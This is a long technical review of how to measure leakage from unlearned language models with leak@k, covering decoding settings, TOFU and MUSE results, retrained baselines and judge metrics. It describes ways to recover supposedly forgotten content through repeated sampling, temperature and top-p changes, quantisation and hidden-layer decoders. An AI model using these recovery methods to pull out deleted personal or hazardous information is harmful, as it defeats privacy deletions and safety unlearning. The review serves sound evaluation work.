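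When every score is 0 or 1, the formula is the usual estimator of pass@k, the probability that a model solves a task in at least one of k attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes that estimate as the chance that k randomly chosen recorded attempts include a success.

The estimate is stable when averaged over many questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one TOFU evaluation 25 times with new random samples, and the standard deviation was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. They label this as a test of RULE, their own unlearning method, but the averages match their results for plain GradDiff.

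For a single question, the estimate is much rougher. With 200 recorded answers and k = 128, one leaking answer gives an estimate of 0.64, because a random group of 128 includes it 64 percent of the time. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is 0. But the binary bound for 200 clean answers is a leak rate of 1.5 percent per answer, and at that rate 128 tries would produce a leak about 85 percent of the time. A leak@128 of 0 for one person's address is therefore weak evidence that the address is safe. Evaluators who must give assurances about individual secrets should also report the bound.

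### How leakage grows with the number of tries

leak@k can only rise as k increases, so one value doesn't describe a model well. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise the whole curve with two numbers, the leakage after one answer and a growth rate γ. Writing L_k for leak@k, they fit

L_k = 1 − (1 − L_1) × k^(−γ).

1 − L_k is the part that has not leaked after k tries. Under this formula, each doubling of k multiplies this part by 2^(−γ). For NPO on TOFU, γ is 0.223, so each doubling shrinks it by about 14 percent. If γ were 0, further tries would reveal nothing new.

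The unleaked part shrinks this slowly because the questions have very different leak rates. For any one question, the chance that no answer leaks is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, but the average over many questions falls more slowly. A question with a leak rate of 10 percent will almost certainly leak within 100 tries, while one with a rate of 0.1 percent has only about a 10 percent chance of doing so. As k grows, questions with tiny leak rates therefore make up more and more of the unleaked part. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the same pattern in repeated attempts at other tasks.

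Schaeffer and colleagues prove which distributions of success rates make the share of unsolved questions fall as a power of k. If the density of questions with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p, the share still unsolved after k tries falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. The reverse also holds under mild conditions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) derives this for success rates that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the distribution has parameters α and β, the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−α), where α is unrelated to the confidence level. Under this model of leak rates, γ would reflect how many questions have leak rates close to zero.

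The fit can still be unreliable beyond the tested range. For any γ above 0, the formula predicts that leakage will approach 100 percent, but the real curve will level off earlier if the decoding settings make a leak impossible for some questions. Predictions from few samples can also be wrong because most of the important questions show no success in a small sample. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that an earlier fitting method, which sorts questions into bins by their observed success rate, is consistently biased downwards.

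### Results on TOFU and MUSE

For the TOFU experiment, Reisizadeh and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the largest forget set, which covers 20 authors. They drew the 200 answers per question by plain sampling at temperature 1. The core metric was entailment. A separate language model scored each answer 1 if a reader would conclude from it that the true answer is probably correct, and 0 otherwise.

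BLUR-NPO in the table uses the NPO loss but treats forgetting and retaining as two linked optimisation problems, one of which takes priority. LoUK is designed to change few of the model's parameters.

| Method | 1 answer | 8 answers | 64 answers | 128 answers | Growth rate γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
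| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.141 |

LoUK is the clearest example of how the number of tries can change the ranking of methods. It leaks in about 5 percent of single answers, less than half as often as BLUR-NPO. Its score remains lower than BLUR-NPO's up to 64 tries but is higher at 128.

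The growth rates do not show this difference, since they are almost the same for the two methods. LoUK's value of 0.141 implies that each doubling of k removes about 9 percent of the unleaked part, but the doubling from 64 to 128 tries removed 23 percent. The fitted formula gives a leakage of 0.52 at 128 tries, well below the measured 0.602, and would probably be further off at 1,000. LoUK may have made many answers rare but not very rare, so that they begin to appear at similar values of k.

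Before unlearning, the model answered correctly in only 29 percent of single draws, so its memory of the authors was far from perfect. The retrained model reached 0.622 at 128 tries, so a large part of the absolute scores must come from something other than remembered content.

Leakage rose even higher on the news half of MUSE, where the core metric is the share of the true answer's key words that appear in the sampled answer. With Llama-2-7B and the same decoding settings, NPO's score rose from 0.23 after one answer to 0.94 after 128, and GradDiff's rose from 0.22 to 0.93. BLUR-NPO again leaked less, and its score rose from 0.12 to 0.79.

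Newer methods have not reduced leakage much. The follow-up paper *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced PARS, which trains small decoders to recover forgotten content from the model's hidden layers and penalises the model for whatever they recover. On the MUSE news questions, PARS had a leak@64 of 80.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, the lowest in the comparison, while the model before unlearning had 96.4. On TOFU, PARS reduced leak@64 from 84.3 to 73.7. The paper's introduction gives this reduction as 82.7 percent, but the numbers in its results table amount to about 13 percent.

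In the same TOFU comparison, RMU's score in the ordinary test fell from 26.7 to 17.4 after unlearning, so it seemed to have forgotten more than GradDiff. But its leak@64 was 96.7, higher than before unlearning. More varied answers could cause this, because 64 different guesses are more likely to include a correct one than 64 similar guesses. The entailment model might also misjudge garbled text.

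### When an average misleads

leak@1 is simply the average score, so the average is the first point on the leakage curve. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of robustness, because it barely changes when an evaluator switches from greedy decoding to sampling. For NPO on TOFU, 19.0 percent of greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5 percent of sampled ones.

Behind these similar numbers, the model's behaviour had changed a lot. Under greedy decoding, 81 percent of the questions were safe and 19 percent leaked. Under sampling, the safe questions leaked in 10.7 percent of answers on average. The questions that had leaked before did so in only 62.4 percent. The two changes almost cancel out:

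0.81 × 0.107 + 0.19 × 0.624 = 0.205.

Averaging over questions loses information about how often each answer leaks. Suppose one model always leaks the answer to one question in 100 and never leaks the others, while another leaks the answer to every question 1 percent of the time. Both have an average leak rate of 0.01. After 100 tries per question, the first model has leaked one answer in 100, and the second has leaked about 63 in 100.

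Averaging over the answers to a single question does not cause this problem. If the core metric is binary, a question's leak rate determines its leak@k for every k. Reisizadeh and colleagues' criticism that Scholten and colleagues measure the average case therefore applies only partly. Scholten and colleagues compute the binary bound separately for each question, and it can be converted into a bound for k tries. The criticism fits the average column and the ED score in their TOFU table better.

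An average is still the right summary when harm grows in proportion to the number of leaks. A provider that wants to know how many of next month's million answers will contain a defamatory claim needs the average rate over the questions users ask. Averages also suit tests of usefulness. Reisizadeh and colleagues report them on the retain set because a model that gives one good answer in 128 is of little use.

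The worst of k is more suitable for a password or a home address, where a single leak causes most of the harm. It applies to an attacker who can also tell which of the k answers is right, for example by trying each password. An attacker who can't check them may just have 128 conflicting answers.

### Training on the model's own leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues blame the leaks partly on the fixed forget set. Ordinary methods lower the probability of the sentences in it, but a model can express the same fact in other sentences. Their method, RULE (Robust Unlearning under LEak@k), therefore adds the model's own leaking answers to the training data. *LEAF-OPD* and other work on reinforcement learning use the name "RULE" for a different unlearning method, so results for "RULE" in other papers may not refer to this one.

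RULE begins with a model that has already gone through an ordinary unlearning method such as GradDiff. In the TOFU experiment, each round worked as follows:

1. Sample 20 answers to every forget-set question and five to every retain-set question.
2. Score the answers with the entailment model and keep those that match the true answer.
3. Add the matching answers to the forget set or the retain set, depending on which question they came from.
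4. Train the model on the enlarged sets for five passes over the data.

Three rounds were enough, and the process took about two hours. By then the model had trained against many of the wordings it was likely to produce, instead of only the one in the benchmark.

On TOFU, RULE with GradDiff had a leakage of 0.001 after one answer and 0.041 after 128, so on average about 16 of the 400 questions would leak at least once in 128 tries, compared with about 298 for NPO. The paper's abstract slightly exaggerates this result as "no information leakage". The average score on the retain set rose from 0.369 before unlearning to 0.397, probably because RULE also trained on the model's own correct answers to those questions.

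Its closest competitor, partial model collapse, also trains on sampled answers, but it selects the ones that a separate model rates highest as safe responses. This method reached 0.149 after 128 tries, and its retain score fell to 0.235.

### Using one metric for training and testing

In the TOFU experiment, the same entailment model selected RULE's training examples and scored the final test, which used the same questions. A low score could therefore mean that the unlearned model stopped revealing the facts, or only that it stopped revealing them in ways the entailment model detects.

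Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers leak a fact, and the entailment model misses one leak in ten, always because of the same unusual phrasing. If training removes every leak that the entailment model detects, measured leakage falls to zero, but 2 percent of answers still contain the fact. A user who sampled 128 answers would have a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

There is no evidence that RULE's model behaves this way, and every metric makes errors. But before training, the kinds of leaks a metric misses matter only as much as they happen to occur in the model's answers. Training against the metric removes the leaks it detects and leaves the others, so it misses a growing share of those that remain.

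Dorna and colleagues check unlearning metrics by training some models with the target knowledge and some without it, then testing how well each metric separates the two groups, a property they call faithfulness. But a metric that separates these models well may still fail on a model trained to score low on it. To check RULE's model for this problem, an evaluator would have to reword the questions and score the answers with a different judge. Repeating the original test with more samples would not help, because the entailment model would keep missing the same leaks.

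The MUSE experiment is a somewhat stricter test because Reisizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write separate training questions from the news articles and checked that none overlapped with the test questions. The filter and the test still used the same kind of metric, word overlap. RULE started from the BLUR-NPO model and reduced leakage over 128 sampled answers from 0.79 to 0.68. With a single answer, its leakage was 0.15, slightly higher than BLUR-NPO's 0.12. Its retain score of 0.20 was the lowest in the comparison.

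The contrast between 0.041 on TOFU and 0.68 on MUSE would make sense if much of RULE's success on TOFU depended on training with the test questions. The contrast doesn't prove this, because the experiments also differ in the model, the starting method, the core metric and the kind of text. In the conference version of their abstract, Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE "an initial step", a description that fits the MUSE result better than the near-zero scores on TOFU.

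## How temperature, top-k and top-p change what leaks

The TOFU and MUSE scores for NPO, GradDiff and RULE all come from plain sampling at temperature 1. Deployed models often sample more narrowly. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct has a default temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, according to Together AI's help page *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025). A token that appears in a quarter of answers under one combination of settings may never appear under another.

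### One suppressed token

In the toy model, Rome has a probability of 0.60, Lima 0.25, Oslo 0.10 and Cairo 0.05. Lima is the answer the model should have forgotten.

Lima's probability rises from 0.012 at temperature 0.2 to 0.28 at temperature 2, but rank measures don't capture this change because Lima ranks second at every temperature. Raising the temperature increases a token's probability only while its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit. That average drops below Lima's logit just above temperature 2, and Lima's probability then falls towards 0.25, the share it would have if all four cities were equally likely. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, an equal share is close to zero, so very high temperatures mostly produce noise.

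Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Lima ranks second, so it cannot appear at k = 1. Its probability is 0.29 at k = 2, 0.26 at k = 3 and 0.25 at k = 4. Raising k above 2 makes Lima slightly less likely because more tokens share the probability.

Top-p sampling keeps a token only if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below p. Rome has a probability of 0.60, so Lima, ranked second, can appear only if p is greater than 0.60. The condition would be the same if Lima's probability were 0.39.

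Samplers usually apply temperature before the top-p cut, so temperature changes the total probability of the tokens ranked above Lima before the cut is made. The table shows Lima's probability for several combinations of settings.

| Temperature | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

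At temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, Lima will never appear, however many answers a tester draws. At temperature 0.2 and top-p 1.0, it appears in only about 1.2 percent of answers, but a set of 128 answers has about an 80 percent chance of including it at least once. With Llama 3.3's default settings, it would appear in about one answer in five.

### Longer answers

Top-k and top-p sampling discard unlikely tokens at every position, so the model can produce a long passage only if every correct token is kept. If each correct token independently has a 95.5 percent chance of being kept, the model can produce only about 10 percent of 50-token passages in full. Hayes and colleagues found a similar proportion with top-p set to 0.9, when Pythia 2.8B could produce only slightly more than 1,000 of 10,000 suffixes from the Enron emails.

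Lowering the temperature can make a model more likely to produce a long passage. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.97 at 49 positions and 0.40 at one position, with only one alternative token at each. Greedy decoding never produces the passage, because the alternative is more likely at one position. Sampling at temperature 1 produces it 9 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the rate rises to 29 percent, because the 49 likely tokens become almost certain. At 0.2 it falls to 12 percent, because the remaining token becomes much less likely. An evaluator who tested only temperatures 0.2 and 1 would miss the higher rate at 0.5.

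Hayes and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with top-k sampling. When they counted emails with at least a 10 percent chance of appearing in a single try, k = 2 gave an extraction rate of about 1.5 percent, higher than k = 40 or k = 80. With more tries, the larger values of k overtook it. Looser settings usually led to more extraction, but not always, because changing any of the three settings can raise or lower the probability of a given token.

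### Why top-p mattered more in the leak@k tests

Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated their leak@k tests with temperatures and top-p values of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. They concluded that top-p is the main driver of leakage on TOFU and that temperature only magnifies it.

On TOFU, leakage stayed nearly constant as the number of tries grew when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but rose clearly when top-p was 1.0, even at temperature 0.2. The toy model shows the same pattern. With top-p at 0.2, decoding is greedy wherever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.2. This is probably the case at most positions in a short factual answer, so changing the temperature has little effect.

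One of their examples asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv, whose name in TOFU is Moshe Ben-David. With p = 0.2, the most revealing of 128 answers from the NPO model named Amos Golan, the same wrong name that the retrained model gave. With p = 1.0, the NPO model produced the correct name. (The table with this example gives a temperature of 0.2, while the text about it gives 1.0.)

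Leaks at temperature 0.2 also come mostly from answers that unlearning has only just displaced as the model's most likely output. If a token has one serious rival, it must be at least 38 percent as likely as that rival before temperature scaling to appear about once in 128 samples at temperature 0.2. At temperature 1, 0.8 percent is enough.

On the MUSE news questions, a higher temperature increased leakage even at p = 0.2, although top-p still had more influence. Flatter distributions could explain this. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.12, the forgotten one 0.10, and 78 others 0.01 each. At temperature 1, the leading token alone does not reach 0.2, so the forgotten token stays in, with a probability of 0.45 after rescaling. At temperature 0.2, the leading token rises to 0.71, so the forgotten one drops out. The unlearned models' answers to the news questions often ramble,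 which suggests that flat distributions are common on these questions.

Top-p also affected RMU more than temperature did on the biology part of WMDP. A rising multiple-choice score is weak evidence of leakage, because 16 random picks from four letters have a 99 percent chance of including the right one. But Reisizadeh and colleagues also asked for free-form answers and had another language model judge them. RMU leaked clearly at temperature 1 and p = 1.0, and hardly at all with both settings at 0.2.

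The NPO model scored 26 percent on the multiple-choice questions at every setting and every number of tries. A score this flat means the model picks nearly the same letter every time, whether or not it is right. Its free-form answers were gibberish, so the stable score is a sign of damage.

### When temperature matters more

The conclusion about top-p depends on the range of values tested. Changing top-p from 0.2 to 1.0 is not equivalent to changing temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, because sampling with a top-p of 0.2 is almost greedy, while sampling at a temperature of 0.2 can still pick tokens that are nearly as likely as the top one.

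When top-p is between 0.9 and 1.0, the permitted tokens often already include the forgotten one. In the toy model at temperature 1, raising p from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers Lima's probability from 0.26 to 0.25, while lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 at p = 0.9 reduces it to zero. Temperature may therefore matter more than top-p for a provider whose top-p is already around 0.9.

Temperature also matters more when the forgotten token ranks second but is far less likely than the top token. If the top token has a probability of 0.999 and the forgotten token has 0.0001, then with no top-p restriction the forgotten token appears once in 10,000 draws at temperature 1 and about once in 10^20 at temperature 0.2.

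Decoding settings can change whether an unlearned model leaks more or less than the retrained model. The next table shows the average share of TOFU answers that the entailment model classified as leaks.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Plain sampling, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 30.8% |
| Retrained model | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| NPO with entropy loss | 25.2% | 24.6% |

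Under greedy decoding, BLUR-NPO leaks slightly more than the retrained model. Under sampling, it leaks about a third less than the retrained model, whose score doubles. NPO's excess over the retrained model shrinks from 10.7 points to 3.7. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of unlearning methods stays almost the same across settings, but the methods' distances from the retrained model change.

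### Making answers on forgotten topics less varied

A provider could prevent many leaks by lowering the temperature or top-p for every question. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the retain set barely changed across settings, but Scholten and colleagues found that a lower temperature made answers less varied on both forgotten and unrelated topics.

They therefore proposed training the model to give less varied answers only on the forget set. Their loss uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

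H = −(p_1 × log p_1 + p_2 × log p_2 + … + p_V × log p_V).

The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.03. Four equally likely cities would have 1.39, and a model that always outputs Rome would have 0. The full training objective is

unlearning loss + λ_f × average entropy on the forget set + λ_r × average entropy on the retain set.

The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers the entropy of answers about forgotten topics. The weight λ_r is zero or slightly negative, which keeps answers on other topics varied. The unlearning loss can come from any existing method, and Scholten and colleagues used NPO.

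The entropy term raises the probability of whichever answer already leads, correct or not. It moves probability from Lima to Rome, as intended, only when Rome leads. If the unlearning loss has failed and Lima still leads, the term makes Lima more likely. The proposal therefore depends on the unlearning loss displacing the old answer first.

The other part of the proposal, adaptive temperature, works during decoding. The system averages the probability of the most likely token over the answer and sets the temperature to 0 if this average exceeds 0.9. Scholten and colleagues chose 0.9 because their models' average confidence had stayed well below it during training. After entropy training, answers about forgotten topics should exceed the threshold and be decoded greedily, while other answers are still sampled randomly.

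On TOFU, the combination reduced NPO's ED score from 0.34 to 0.20, almost entirely by making the answers less varied. General usefulness fell slightly. The strongest entropy weight lowered TOFU's utility score from 0.503 to 0.492 with the 10 percent forget set, and the score fell from 0.503 to 0.469 with the 5 percent set. On questions about real authors and world facts, a negative λ_r kept the answers at least as varied as those of plain NPO.

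The method makes the model less like the retrained one, which gives varied guesses about authors it has never seen. If the model gives the same answer each time a question about one person is repeated, that could be a sign that someone asked for that person's data to be removed. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should keep answers varied and still never produce the sensitive tokens.

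### The gain did not carry over to leak@k

When Reisizadeh and colleagues later tested NPO with an entropy loss, it leaked slightly more than plain NPO. Its leak@k score was 0.246 after one answer, compared with 0.206 for plain NPO, and 0.764 after 128 answers, compared with 0.745. Their study differs from the earlier one in almost every respect.

| | Scholten and colleagues | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
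|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-1.5 | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Core metric | Word overlap | Entailment |
| Top-p value | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Adaptive temperature | Yes | None described |
| Score for plain NPO | 0.34 (ED score) | 0.745 (leak@128) |
| Score with entropy loss | 0.20 (ED score) | 0.764 (leak@128) |

The top-p value alone could explain much of the difference. If entropy training raises the probability of the most likely token to 0.95 at every position, a top-p value of 0.9 removes all other tokens and every answer is identical. With a top-p value of 1.0, the model samples a different token once in 20 tokens on average, so 79 percent of 30-token answers include at least one such token.

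Another likely cause is the learning rate, which was ten times lower in the later study, so the entropy loss may hardly have changed the model. If the loss had made answers less varied, leakage should have grown more slowly with the number of tries, but the growth rate was 0.229 with the loss and 0.223 without it. The model also leaked more often under greedy decoding, so more of the old answers were still the most likely outputs, which an entropy loss would reinforce.

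The later result is therefore a weak test of the original proposal, which used adaptive temperature and different training settings. It does show that adding an entropy term to NPO doesn't reliably reduce leakage.

Adaptive temperature protects a model only if the provider controls decoding. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and can also partly reverse the entropy training by raising the temperature. If training has reduced a forgotten token's probability to 0.01 and the only other candidate has 0.99, sampling at temperature 2 raises the forgotten token's probability to 0.09.

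*Divergence Decoding* (2026) also changes decoding, but it adjusts the logits using the difference between two small models, one trained on the forget set and one on the retain set. A version that trains this behaviour into the main model's weights matched the retrained model's leak@k on TOFU.

### Recovery with five samples

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, published in August 2026, measures how much ordinary sampling recovers from a wider range of models. It tests six unlearning methods on three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten questions that the model still answers correctly. For the sampling test, the researchers drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, and counted the fact as recovered if at least one answer was correct.

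For comparison, they took a single greedy answer after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision (4 bits in this test).

The table gives the recovery rates for single-hop questions, which ask for one fact directly, with the percentage for sampling first and the one for quantisation second. Task vectors subtract the weight changes from overtraining a model on the forget set. PALU flattens the highest logits at the start of sensitive passages, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words from the forget set.

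| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 / 85.7 | 18.0 / 79.7 | 82.6 / 77.7 |
| NPO | 49.2 / 82.3 | 29.8 / 82.1 | 39.0 / 86.9 |
| Task vectors | 32.6 / 39.0 | 15.9 / 66.4 | 32.5 / 56.8 |
| PALU | 4.0 / 4.0 | 51.8 / 51.2 | 30.3 / 0.0 |
| RMU | 73.5 / 59.2 | 32.1 / 27.6 | 33.7 / 17.9 |
| Attention shifting | 78.1 / 55.9 | 96.0 / 79.0 | 90.8 / 0.0 |

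Sampling recovered between 4.0 and 96.0 percent, with a median of about 36 percent. It recovered more than quantisation in nine of the 18 cases and less in eight. Quantisation always did better against NPO and task vectors, while sampling always did better against RMU and attention shifting. A model that passes one of these tests may therefore fail the other.

Five answers per question is a small sample for detecting rare leaks. If every question had the same leak rate, a recovery rate of 4.0 percent after five answers would rise to about 65 percent after 128. If a few questions leak readily and the others never do, it would stay at 4.0 percent. The benchmark's result is compatible with both. A recovery rate of 96.0 percent after five answers implies that at least 47 percent of single answers were correct on average, so those facts were barely hidden.

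The recovery rate also leaves out the questions the model never stopped answering. On Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent has a lower recovery rate than PALU (18.0 percent compared with 51.8 percent), but it reduced accuracy on single-hop questions by only 29 percent, while PALU reduced it by 80 percent. Out of 100 facts the original model could give, the gradient ascent model still gives about 71 in the ordinary test, and sampling adds about five. The PALU model gives about 20 and sampling adds about 42, so it reveals fewer facts overall despite its higher recovery rate.

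The lowest rate, 4.0 percent, is hard to interpret for the same reason. For PALU on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the benchmark's tables shows accuracy falling by 21 percent on single-hop questions, while the text gives a forgetting score of 93 percent.

The comparison doesn't include a retrained model, so some recovered answers may be guesses. Sampling recovered more from multi-hop questions, which require combining facts, in 14 of the 18 cases. But one of these questions asks on which continent a person held citizenship, and five varied guesses have a good chance of including the right one.

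### Settings that an evaluation should report

Hayes and colleagues argue that an extraction rate measured at one temperature is still useful to someone sampling at another, because the rates they measured followed similar trends. That is reasonable for an average over 10,000 emails, but not for a single secret, which can go from impossible to common when one setting changes.

For a hosted model, the main test should use the provider's settings. For a model with public weights, it should cover several temperatures with top-k and top-p turned off. The evaluator can compute exact sequence probabilities for every combination of settings from the same saved logits, but leak@k requires sampling new answers for each one.

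A reader can interpret or repeat the test only if the evaluation reports:

- the temperature, top-k and top-p values, the order in which the software applies them, and any defaults that it adds
- any rule that changes these values during an answer, such as adaptive temperature
- the number of answers drawn per question, as well as the sampling budget k for which it gives a score
- the maximum length of an answer (Scholten and colleagues used 64 tokens, so a fact that would have come later could not count as a leak)
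- the numerical precision of the weights
- the core metric, including the judge model and its instructions if there is one
- the scores of the original model and, if there is one, the retrained model under exactly the same settings.

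## Telling recovered content from lucky guesses

An evaluation needs the retrained model's score because even a model that has never seen the forget set will produce some of the set's content in enough tries. Suppose such a model guesses at random among four options. A single guess is right 25 percent of the time, but at least one of eight guesses is right 1 − 0.75^8, or 90 percent, of the time. An evaluator who scores only the most revealing of the eight answers would wrongly record a leak on nine out of ten questions.

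The table shows how quickly this chance grows for facts with different numbers of equally likely answers.

| Possible answers | 1 try | 8 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 90% | more than 99.9% |
| 12 (month of birth) | 8% | 50% | more than 99.9% |
| 50 (US state) | 2% | 15% | 92% |
| 1,000 (three-digit code) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 (six-digit code) | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.01% |

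The core metric, which classifies each answer as leaking or not, also introduces errors. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, 72 percent of sets of 128 harmless answers will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^128). Reducing that share to 5 percent would require a metric that wrongly flags only about one harmless answer in 2,500. Confirming such a low error rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 7,500 hand-checked harmless answers with no false alarms.

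### The retrained model's scores on TOFU

In the TOFU experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the retrained model had a leak@k score (the expected score of the most revealing of k answers) of 0.169 for one answer and 0.622 for 128. The next table shows how far the other models scored above or below the retrained model.

| Model | Difference after 1 answer | Score after 128 answers | Difference after 128 answers |
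|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.119 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| GradDiff | +0.092 | 0.835 | +0.213 |
| NPO | +0.037 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| LoUK | −0.120 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | −0.060 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| RULE with GradDiff | −0.168 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

A model retrained without the forget set would also get most of NPO's score of 0.745, so the score doesn't mean that unlearning failed on three quarters of the questions. Unlearning only had to remove the 0.264 gap between the original model and the retrained one. NPO removed slightly more than half of that gap, and GradDiff removed about a fifth. LoUK and BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model, though LoUK's margin of 0.020 is only about twice the variation one would expect from drawing new samples.

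The retrained model's high score is less surprising given that it has trained on 180 of TOFU's 200 authors. Feng and colleagues found that this training helps with questions about the other 20. The wording of a question can also narrow the possible answers, for example by naming the author's birthplace.

### Do almost all methods fail?

The abstract of the leak@k paper (Reisizadeh and colleagues) states that "almost all" existing unlearning methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The TOFU results support a weaker claim, that five of seven methods left more of the content in the model's answers than retraining would have. With one sampled answer per question, the retrained model leaked in 16.8 percent of answers, compared with 28.5 percent for RMU, 26.1 percent for GradDiff, and 25.2 percent for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. Plain NPO and NPO with an entropy loss also leaked more than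 the retrained model, while BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less.

Reisizadeh and colleagues use an absolute standard because, they argue, a single leaked answer can be catastrophic. They also argue that if even the worst of k answers leaks nothing, that is sufficient for successful unlearning. It is sufficient, but not necessary if the aim is to match retraining, because the retrained model fails this test on most TOFU questions.

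The better standard depends on the harm. An absolute limit makes sense for hazardous knowledge, because working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whether the model memorised them or worked them out. For privacy requests, comparison with a retrained model is more informative. If a model trained without a person's data guesses their birthplace just as often, a correct guess reveals nothing that the deleted data contributed.

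### Which examples show a leak?

The MUSE question about the bus to Hel is a weak example of recovered content, because the retrained model also gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of its 64 answers. Two other news questions in the leak@k paper have the same problem. One asks how much data a group of hackers stole from a Russian weapons-maker (100 gigabytes), and the other asks how many job cuts Vodafone has announced (11,000). For each question, at least one of the retrained model's 128 answers included the correct figure. A round number such as 100 is easy to guess, and one of the BBC articles in the retain set may mention the job cuts.

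The TOFU examples are better evidence. NPO's model correctly named the author born in Tel Aviv, and the retrained model did not. In another example, the correct answer is leadership, the main subject of the invented author Ji-Yeon Park's books. Both NPO and BLUR-NPO revealed this within 128 answers, but the retrained model's most revealing answer was psychology. BLUR-NPO can therefore leak a fact that the retrained model doesn't guess, even though its average score is lower.

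*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also cautions against relying on averages, because a model with nearly the same accuracy as the retrained one may have unlearned individual examples differently. An evaluator should therefore compare the two models question by question.

The comparison should also include how often each model gives the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 669, and the unlearned model gives it in 20 of 64 tries while the retrained model gives it once. Both have a worst-of-64 score of 1, but someone who kept asking the unlearned model would keep seeing 669 and could reasonably conclude that it was correct.

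### Scores far below the retrained model

RULE's model leaks at least once in 128 answers on about 16 of the 400 TOFU questions, compared with about 249 for the retrained model. The model trained with partial model collapse also leaks far less than guessing would produce. These models must be refusing, giving less varied answers, or avoiding the correct ones, and the average score doesn't show which.

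A model can reveal the correct answer by never giving it. If a model guesses at random among four options, the chance that it never picks the correct one in 128 tries is about 1 in 10^16. An observer who regularly sees three of the options but never sees the fourth can therefore infer that the fourth is correct. This works only if the observer can list the plausible answers, so the risk is much smaller for a full name than for a multiple-choice question.

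A refusal doesn't have this problem, but it may reveal that someone requested the deletion. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) test for this with an attacker who scores how abnormal a model's answers look, both on forget-set questions and on generic or synthetic questions used for comparison. The result is the probability that a random forget-set answer scores higher than a random comparison answer, so 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two groups.

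On TOFU's largest forget set, four of the eleven methods in the study passed this test, three partially passed, and four failed, including GradDiff and RMU. NPO passed but damaged performance on the retain set too much.

Tiwary and colleagues propose making deletion less visible by drawing draft answers from the original model. Their system rejects a draft if it is much more likely under the original model than under the unlearned one, then draws another with the rejected draft's content words blocked. The user sees more natural answers, but the provider must keep running a model that still contains the deleted data.

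A very low score on sampled answers doesn't prove that the model has lost the information either. In later work, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a model's hidden layers can carry information about an answer even when its output carries none. One MUSE question is about the year of Elton John's stag party. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a small decoder trained on one of its hidden layers gave the correct year, 2005. Years are easy to guess, however, so this example would be more convincing if the same kind of decoder failed on the retrained model.

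A model that produces the unlearned content far less often than the retrained model may well be safer against someone seeking hazardous information. But it may be worse than a model that guesses normally for someone who wants no trace of their data to remain.

### False alarms from core metrics

Reisizadeh and colleagues compare four core metrics on two TOFU answers. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. The entailment and judge-model metrics both test whether the generated answer conveys the true answer.

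In one example, the model should have forgotten that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and it answers that she writes fantasy. In the other, it correctly reveals that Hsiao Yun-Hwa is part of the LGBTQ+ community.

| Core metric | Wrong genre (no leak) | Correct identity (leak) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Entailment | 0 | 1 |
| Judge model | 0 | 1 |

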